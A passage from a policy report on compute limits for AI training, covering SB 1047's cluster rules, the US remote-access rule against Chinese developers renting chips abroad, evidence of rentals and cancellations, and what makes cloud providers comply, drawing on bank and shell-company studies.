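SB 1047 defined a cluster as machines on a fast network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than 130 times the BIS threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The bill would have affected only a handful of sites. Unlike BIS, California would not have capped a customer's capacity. The operator's duties would have depended on whether the customer had enough compute for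 a dangerous model, and the operator would have had to ask what the customer planned to do with it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, not to the duties on cluster operators. He thought that approach could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for developers but dropped the duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers.

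## What happened when Chinese developers rented restricted chips abroad?

The closest real test of a compute limit that depends on cloud providers is the American attempt to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers through export controls. The United States has blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could rent them in other countries until the remote access rule capped those rentals. Much of the evidence is weak, since it consists mainly of press reports with unnamed sources, a few documents, and estimates based on incomplete counts of chips.

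### Rentals before the rule

In one of the smallest but best-documented cases, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The university spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) and bought the service through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. At Amazon's September 2026 list price, that would pay for about three weeks on one machine with eight H100s. The new cap would not affect a customer of that size, and Amazon may have known only about the intermediary.

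Commercial developers rented far more. The Chinese company INF Tech reportedly had access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, a generation newer than the H100. If they were B200s, their capacity was about seven times what the cap now allows. The chip count appears in Introl's company blog, which collects other people's reporting, so it is weaker evidence than the university's procurement papers.

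Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. That may be why so few cases involve American data centres, though small rentals through intermediaries would also be hard to spot.

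Public records show signs of the trade. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. DayOne, which runs two large data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes this to be ByteDance. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL.

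The most serious accusation came in 2026, when the White House said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to an interview with the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

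Some separate evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories train on such chips. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could obtain only by renting or smuggling them. But these signs can't show whether the chips were in Thailand, Malaysia or China.

### How much of China's compute was rented?

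The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of that year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. It estimated that about three quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

IFP added up China's compute from four sources: Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Its total for 2026, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, was the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, of which China rented about 1 million. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented. The published rented share for 2026 is 24 per cent, which probably reflects an unrounded figure closer to 1.1 million, since 1 million would be only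 22 per cent.

The table compares two estimates by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, with IFP's. Figures marked "implied" were calculated for this report from the published ones.

| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Over 0.9 million (implied) | 2.7 million | Over a third |
| IFP, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
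| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in large clusters | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027, made before the rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31% |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth because its figure for total compute grew much more than its figure for the rented part. ChinaTalk also built a new model between the two estimates, so the fall doesn't show that Chinese customers were leaving foreign data centres. Estimates of China's total compute vary more than estimates of the rented part, which are fairly close to one another.

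That agreement may be less reassuring than it looks, because the estimates draw on some of the same scarce information. Data-centre operators rarely name their tenants, so ChinaTalk had to judge which of the sites tracked by Epoch AI probably had Chinese customers. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity it found was at three sites in Johor, so a mistake about one site's tenants could change the total considerably. ChinaTalk also checked its April total by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The check is weak, since ChinaTalk acknowledges a good deal of guesswork in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

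Untraced rentals could make the true share higher. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's compute by more than 60 per cent, which would make rented compute over 37 per cent of the total.

The rented share of all compute also understates how much rentals matter for training large models, which requires many chips in one cluster. Rented clusters are much larger than those built from Chinese chips. When ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third. It calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel", which seems right. Still, a limit on foreign rentals covers a substantial part of the compute Chinese laboratories use for their best models.

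### The first weeks after the rule

In the week the rule appeared, Moonshot withdrew from a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cites two people with direct knowledge of the deal. The Jakarta Post adds that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, rather than the more usual 15 per cent.

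The contract was almost certainly large enough to need a licence. At $5.45 per chip-hour, the median on-demand price for the newest chips in November, $150 million would rent more than 600 chips even over five years, well above the cap of 223 B300s. But the cluster was not due to start work until 2027 at the earliest, so Moonshot gave up only future capacity.

The Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, also changed its plans. A day after the rule took effect, it gave up a deposit and ended a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier. Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips, a person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Mint as *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Damac did not respond to the newspaper, so the rule's role in its decision is inferred from the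 timing.

Bankers were reconsidering loans to Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, for chips that ByteDance would use, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Aolani had already begun looking for other customers. It wants at least 70 per cent of its clients to be American companies by mid-2027.

The largest reported cancellation came in early November, before there was a rule. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. BIS had also used ordinary export licensing to hold back a large expansion. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it. ChinaTalk estimated that approval would have roughly doubled the compute available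 to Chinese companies abroad.

On 24 November the US government added Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities to its trade blacklist. One of the six, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. Malaysia's trade ministry said data-centre operators would be told not to host or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. The next day Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports. Malaysia, which has most of the rented chips, therefore gave the American limit some support, at least in public statements.

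### Less compute, dearer compute, or compute from elsewhere?

A limit on rentals can leave a developer with less compute, make it pay more for the same amount, or make it switch to another source. For example, if Moonshot loses a cluster in Indonesia and rents an equal one elsewhere at twice the price, the limit raises its costs without reducing its compute.

The evidence is strongest for a narrow version of the first effect, which is that some Chinese developers will have less compute abroad than they had planned. Moonshot's cancelled contract is direct evidence of this, if the report is accurate. Oracle's cancellation is also direct evidence, although it resulted from officials' pressure rather than the rule. Neither case shows that Chinese developers as a group are using less compute than before.

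DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, including the length of the documents it accepts. This may not reflect such a fall, because people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the company was moving compute from the chatbot to training. Moonshot had also suspended new subscriptions in July, after releasing Kimi K3, and apologised for limits on usage in October, so the shortage began well before the rule.

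Most reports of high prices also predate the rule. According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million) per server. Bloomberg put this at roughly four and a half times the American rate.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank for the purchase, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

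Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and neither took part in nor approved the financing. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Super Micro, which made the servers, said it did no business with them. The documents were filings with regulators in Beijing, according to The Standard, which makes them better evidence than an anonymous remark. But a borrower has a reason to claim a well-known customer, so Moonshot's denial could be true. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or hidden a customer.

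If the contract is genuine, its price shows how the older ban on shipping chips to China had affected prices there. Neither that price nor the large advance payment in Indonesia can show the new rule's effect, because the rule appeared three months after the contract and Moonshot agreed to the payment while renting abroad still seemed lawful. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) reports a plausible forecast by Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, that the rule will raise costs for Chinese AI companies.

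Prices for other customers could fall at the same time. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that South-East Asian operators may have to offer discounts to replace their Chinese clients. A widening gap between what barred and ordinary customers pay for the same chips would be good evidence that the cap was working, but a general rise in rental prices would not, because prices were already rising everywhere.

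There is plenty of evidence that Chinese developers look for compute elsewhere, but much less that they find enough. In early November, before the rule, Moonshot was reportedly in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. It wanted them mainly for running models but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which relays a CNBC report. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) covered the same approaches on 6 November. The new cap applies in Europe as well as in Malaysia, so an openly Chinese customer gains nothing by moving there.

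Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were exploring chip rentals in Europe and the United States through local entities with no obvious ties to China. The insiders thought this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

Huawei's AI chips are the main lawful alternative inside China. People familiar with the matter say DeepSeek has been training its next large model, V5, on them. If DeepSeek succeeds, it will show that a lab can train a leading model without American chips, but other labs could do the same only if Huawei made enough chips. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

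Chinese companies have also tried to get more Nvidia hardware into China. The Standard reports that in October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Orders that large would matter if Nvidia delivered them, but the report describes only orders, not working machines.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. IFP's figure for 2026 is about 22 per cent. The cap may encourage smuggling. According to Mint, some industry officials expect small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers to disappear and ship their chips to China.

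### Why a few weeks of data can't settle it

At the end of November, the big sites in Johor could still keep their Chinese tenants, because the licence deadline was not until February. The reports of the first two weeks are therefore about new contracts, land and loans, which companies can cancel quickly. They contain little about the million or so H100-equivalents already in use.

BIS's licensing decisions could also greatly change the result. If BIS interprets the exclusion for recommender systems generously, ByteDance might keep much of its capacity in Johor by declaring that it uses the chips only to recommend videos. Enforcement is uncertain too. Last year, eight American export-control officers covered the whole world, though the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand.

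If Chinese laboratories have less compute next spring, the US and Chinese governments will both have contributed. The same rule also ended a procedure that let chip factories certify for themselves that they could supply Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu as a result, so those companies may have fewer chips of their own design. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia H200s that Washington would allow.

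New models won't quickly reveal a loss of compute either, because a model released in January may have been trained on chips rented the previous summer. Better training methods can also hide the loss, as can distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

ChinaTalk has published a forecast of how much later China's large clusters would reach a given total capacity with the rule than without it. Later data could test this forecast. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay China by between five and six months, and stopping a fifth by a little over two.

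The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. The forecast is about compute, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American AI models to be smaller than the gap in compute. After February, the most useful evidence would be how many licences BIS grants and which customers use the three Johor sites.

### How a ban differs from an agreed limit

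The Chinese government has not accepted this limit. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response. A Chinese laboratory that obeys the cap gets nothing in return, because its American competitors can still use as much compute as they can buy.

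American firms may get the chips that Chinese clients give up. Aolani and other operators in South-East Asia are looking for American customers, and James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told the Wall Street Journal that only American firms could match the demand from Chinese clients. In that case the ban would move compute from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the total. Under an agreed limit on the whole industry's compute, the chips would have to stand idle or replace others.

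Developers also have less reason to comply with restrictions imposed on them than with limits they accept in exchange for their rivals' restraint. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that people in Washington who want a larger lead over China could not say how large it should be. If no lead is large enough, a Chinese company has no reason to think that compliance will end the restrictions, and it has good reason to invest in Huawei chips, hidden ownership and smuggling. A developer that had accepted a limit in exchange for restraint could let inspectors see its records. It might still cheat, but it would risk losing its rivals' restraint if it were caught.

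The amount of evasion in the Chinese case is therefore a poor guide to how much evasion an agreed limit would face. A ban has the advantage that it doesn't collapse when its target withdraws consent. The behaviour of the intermediaries is probably a better guide to other limits, since Oracle and Aolani had commercial reasons to keep their Chinese customers. Oracle gave up a five-year lease under informal pressure, and some South-East Asian operators already had contracts that let them cut off Chinese buyers if American export controls changed.

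## Why would a provider resist, and what makes it comply?

Oracle gave up its lease to Tencent after officials objected, but other providers may resist, because enforcing a limit usually means losing a paying customer. A provider can lobby against a rule, check its customers only as a formality, refuse to comply, go to court, or enforce the limit on customers while exempting its own laboratory. Disputes over American rules show what providers object to. The best evidence on what makes gatekeepers comply comes from banks and from firms that set up companies, because researchers have tested how they behave.

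### Lobbying

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out computing capacity.) Many of the objections were about cost. Commerce had estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. i2Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a checking system.

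The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such checks, and a web host wouldn't need to examine customers as closely as a bank does. Still, $39 looks low for tracing a company's ownership through two layers of holding companies. The dispute hardly matters for a limit on large clusters, because even $4,500 is only about 0.03 per cent of the $17 million it costs to rent 10,000 H100s for 30 days at the one-year contract price.

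Providers also expected to lose customers. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without verifying all of them, so the proposal would in effect have covered Americans too. Eleven trade associations warned in a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), that customers abroad might suspect American providers of collecting personal data for the police. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large cloud companies, added in its own filing, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), that foreign governments might copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists. These are serious objections to a rule that might have covered web hosting and private-browsing services. They are weaker for customers renting thousands of chips, who have normally already negotiated a contract and given their bank details.

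The associations also doubted that the checks would work. They relied on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee of industry executives, which concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. That argument is persuasive for hackers, who may need one cheap server for an afternoon, but a customer occupying thousands of chips for weeks would find a false identity much harder to keep up.

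Some cloud companies supported customer checks in principle. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reported in 2023 that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting them, and warned that such rules could entrench large companies that can easily afford to comply. A year later Microsoft objected to the "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" in the Commerce Department's version (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The software trade association BSA thought the checks could help if they focused on the most capable models. Part of the industry's opposition was therefore to how broad the proposal was, and a rule limited to very large customers might meet less resistance.

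Industry opposed the AI Diffusion Rule more strongly. In January 2025 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, asked Commerce to publish it as a proposal first, according to Nairametrics' *Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta kick against new rule limiting global access* (2025). An Oracle executive called it "the Mother of All Regulations on the commercial cloud industry". Lobbying probably contributed to the failure of both this rule and the 2024 proposal, but a new administration also took office that month.

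The remote access rule is open for comment until January 2027, and no large provider appears to have published a comment yet. The 2024 arguments about cost and lost customers apply to this rule too. Much of the complaint about ordinary web users does not, because of the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, but a data centre still has to find out who owns its smaller customers to know whether they count towards the total.

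### Paper checks, lawsuits and exemptions

A provider can also comply only on paper, by collecting a certificate from every customer without checking whether it is true. CCIA predicted something like this in 2024. The proposal offered companies with good anti-abuse programmes an exemption from identity checks, but Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. CCIA expected many companies to "choose to invest in ineffective CIPs" instead, meaning customer identification programmes that met the letter of the rule.

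i2Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. It had a reasonable argument, since providers often can't see what a customer is training. But a provider that may take the customer's word for everything has no reason to look at its own billing records. A regulator could accept the customer's statement about purpose and still require the provider to check the amount of compute.

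Under the remote access rule, it is risky for a chip supplier not to ask a data centre for information, because the data centre's failure to supply it can count as the supplier's knowledge of a violation. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS also wants the ownership checks to catch companies that restructure or spin off a unit to escape the rule. These provisions give companies a reason to ask and answer questions, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the answers.

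Open refusal is hard to find in the record, perhaps because a provider that refuses openly shows the government whom to investigate. Providers are more likely to sue. CCIA warned that the 2024 proposal would face "significant legal challenges" because the emergency-powers statute behind it does not let the president regulate dealings among Americans and exempts the flow of information across borders. Those arguments don't apply directly to the remote access rule, which rests on the 2018 export-control statute. A challenger to that rule could instead cite BIS's long-held view that computing services were outside export controls. Even a provider that eventually loses can benefit from suing if the court suspends the rule in the meantime.

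Providers have not yet needed to ask for an exemption for their own laboratories, because neither the 2024 proposal nor the remote access rule's cap would limit an American provider's own training. A cap on all developers would make the issue unavoidable. Providers may welcome a restriction that falls on somebody else. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly backed a bill to give American companies priority over Chinese buyers of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia?*. Both would have been among the bill's main beneficiaries, so their support is poor evidence that they would accept a cap on their own chips.

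### When does a breach pay?

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a choice in which the offender compares the gain with the expected penalty. For a provider that cares only about money, compliance pays when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *G* is the profit from the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the probability that the government both detects the breach and imposes the penalty.

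The 2018 export-control statute set the maximum civil penalty per violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A court can punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar an offender from American exports.

The contract Moonshot abandoned in Indonesia was reportedly worth $150 million. Assuming a profit margin of 30 per cent, a provider would gain $45 million from a contract of that size. A fine of twice the contract's value, or $300 million, would deter the provider only if the probability of detection and punishment exceeded 45/300, or 15 per cent. A single fine of $300,000 would not deter it even if detection were certain.

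The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. In the table, all the amounts are invented except the contract value.

| Situation | Gain from breach | Loss if caught | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider would otherwise not have bought the chips | $45 million | $300 million | Over 15% |
| A lawful customer would pay $140 million for the same chips | $10 million | $300 million | Over 3.3% |
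| The barred customer pays $300 million, twice what a lawful one would | $150 million | $600 million | Over 25% |
| The fine is only twice the profit | $45 million | $90 million | Over 50% |
| The provider also loses $600 million in profit because it can't buy new chips | $45 million | $900 million | Over 5% |

A shortage of chips therefore makes compliance cheaper for a provider, as long as lawful customers pay almost as much as barred ones. If barred customers offer a large premium, the provider again has a financial reason to break the limit. A successful limit may itself create that premium by making compute scarcer for barred customers.

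The fourth row is close to a real case. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle a case over about $1.1 billion of shipments to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS described this as more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit, but it was far below twice the value of the shipments. If a provider expects a similar settlement, the government needs to catch nearly half of all breaches to deter it. It is also uncertain how BIS would value a rental when setting a fine under the new rule, since the law refers to transactions and BIS has always applied it mainly to goods.

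### Losing the supply of chips

Losing access to new chips may deter a provider more than a fine, because it can happen quickly and without a trial. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months later, while a criminal investigation was still open. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

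A neocloud that needs each new generation of chips to keep its customers could lose more from being on Nvidia's list than from any likely fine. Under the remote access rule, BIS can similarly notify individual suppliers that they need a licence to ship to a particular data-centre operator, which could stop deliveries to it without a new regulation. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA, so a government may have its own reasons to discipline local operators.

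Nvidia can set conditions too. In November 2026 it told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. It is unclear how well Nvidia can check this.

The threat of withholding new chips has limits. Megaspeed had lost its supply of new chips but was still using its old ones to serve Chinese customers from South-East Asian data centres when the remote access rule appeared. An operator that plans to close after serving one customer doesn't need future chips. Google designs its own chips, and the government would hesitate to cut off Amazon or Microsoft because so many businesses and public agencies depend on them.

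Banking shows how size can protect an offender. In 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its money-laundering checks, which had let Mexican drug traffickers move hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank. It paid about $1.9 billion, but the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. The following year the attorney general told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

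### What happened when researchers asked for shell companies

Banks and company-formation firms have had know-your-customer duties for longer than cloud providers have. Owners can hide behind shell companies, which have little or no business of their own. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014) explains that since 2003, governments bound by the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, have promised to ensure timely access to information about companies' real owners.

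For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies asked for this information. They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all.

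In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) randomly varied the emails to find out what changed a firm's behaviour. Offering to pay a premium made firms less likely to comply. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. When the supposed customer looked like a corruption risk, fewer firms replied, but fewer also demanded the required documents, even though they should have checked a risky customer more thoroughly.

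*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens were also the ones that responded to mentions of international law. A plausible explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to enforce the rules while neglecting their own firms. If so, a government can't assume that its own providers will comply more reliably than foreign ones.

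The experiments measured what firms wrote in emails, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The product also often cost a few thousand dollars at most, so firms had little reason to investigate customers. Even so, many firms ignored a duty that nearly every government had accepted, and they complied less when offered a premium. The same could happen with compute, where barred customers have offered very large premiums.

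### What bank rules achieve, and whom they hurt

It is harder to measure whether checks on customers reduce crime. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that these policies affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. Those figures count money that authorities recover, so they miss crimes that the rules prevent. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, found signs of an effect in Colombia, where bank deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking after the country introduced stricter rules. The affected banks then cut lending in other places, so the rules also hurt borrowers with no connection to drugs.

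Banks can also respond to the rules by dropping whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts, citing weak controls against crime. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. It won a High Court injunction that kept its account open for a time.

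The deterrence condition explains why banks do this. Suppose a customer earns the bank $50,000 a year, and there is one chance in a thousand that serving it will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the bank does better to close the account, even though 999 in 1,000 such customers would cause no trouble. Raising the penalty makes the bank drop more customers unless it can cheaply tell which ones are dangerous.

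Compute providers have similar incentives. Under the new cap, a Chinese customer may lawfully rent some capacity in Malaysia, but that capacity counts towards the site's total, and the operator must investigate ownership. A cautious operator may turn away every Chinese customer, as well as a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese investor. In 2024, i2Coalition predicted such over-compliance and warned that providers might have to refuse people living under repressive governments who couldn't prove their identity. Operators such as Aolani have reportedly tried to find American clients, which may be partly an example of over-compliance, though fear of future restrictions would explain it equally well.

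### Is a cloud provider like a bank?

The comparison works well for ownership. A Chinese laboratory can rent chips through a shell company, just as a money launderer can open a bank account through one, and both can add a second company to hide the first. The firms in the experiments are a reasonable guide to how a small reseller might behave when nobody is watching.

Large clusters are easier to supervise than bank accounts. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, by Interconnected's count, but so few large cloud providers and customers that a regulator could examine each one every year. Criminal payments look much like other payments, whereas the electricity company can measure how much power a large data centre draws. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power figures can reveal an unreported cluster, but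 not who its customer is.

In another respect, enforcement is harder for compute than for banking. Few banks would fail if they lost their largest depositor, but a neocloud such as CoreWeave can depend on one customer for nearly half its revenue. A provider in that position can't treat the revenue it would lose by suspending that customer as an ordinary business expense, and the customer knows this.

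### Which remedies would work?

Liability is the obvious remedy, but its effect depends on how much a provider must know before it is liable. A law that punishes only providers that knew of a breach gives them a reason not to look, while one that punishes every breach regardless of care gives them a reason to drop any customer who seems risky. The remote access rule is a compromise, because it presumes knowledge but lets the supplier rebut that presumption.

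Liability can also extend along the chain of resellers. Under the 2024 proposal, American providers would have had to investigate a foreign reseller's failures and, if necessary, end the relationship, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024). This would have helped where American courts could not reach the reseller. Personal liability for senior managers can also matter if a company treats fines as a business expense. GNI, a coalition for online privacy and free expression, objected that the proposal might expose individual managers to liability.

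A safe harbour protects a provider from punishment if it has taken specified steps. It reduces de-risking because an honest mistake no longer threatens the company, and i2Coalition and CCIA both wanted clearer protection of this kind. IST, a security think tank, studied a version in which several providers would share a programme against abuse. For a limit on compute, a provider could qualify by tracing the owners of every customer above a certain number of chips, keeping usage records and answering official queries within a few days. The protection would have to be stable enough to justify the expense. The 2024 exemption was not, because it could be revoked. The protection should also lapse if the provider ignores evidence in its own records. Otherwise it will reward checks that exist only on paper, which CCIA predicted.

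Somebody therefore has to test the checks. The 2024 proposal relied on annual certificates from providers, backed by government inspection. Independent auditors could do more of this work, but they have a conflict of interest if the provider chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem among factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

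A government could pay for audits of cloud providers through a levy and assign the auditors itself. It could also copy the shell-company researchers and send test customers with concealed owners. A test order for 64 chips from a reseller would be easy to place. An order for 10,000 would need a convincing company and a large deposit, so auditors would do better to examine the biggest customers' contracts and billing records.

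Paying providers to comply addresses their complaint about cost. The United States did this for telephone companies in 1994, when Congress authorised $500 million to help them adapt their networks for lawful wiretaps. A grant towards the $1 million set-up cost might keep small providers in the market and reduce the advantage that large ones gain from regulation.

Compensating providers for lost contracts is a worse idea. It would cost $45 million in the example above and give providers a reason to exaggerate how much business they had turned away. During a shortage, they would often collect compensation for chips they had already rented to someone else.

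## What happens when customers or governments replace the provider?

A provider that enforces a limit can switch off only its own machines, and the customer may then find machines elsewhere. No provider appears to have cut off a large AI laboratory to enforce a compute limit. The closest evidence comes from cloud companies that cut off other kinds of customers for reasons unrelated to AI training.

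### Three customers that lost their provider

AWS hosted Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, until the weekend after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account the following night because Parler was failing to deal with posts that encouraged violence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, went offline as scheduled. It sued the next morning, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. The judge found that another clause let AWS suspend or terminate at once, and on 21 January she refused to order AWS to restore the service.

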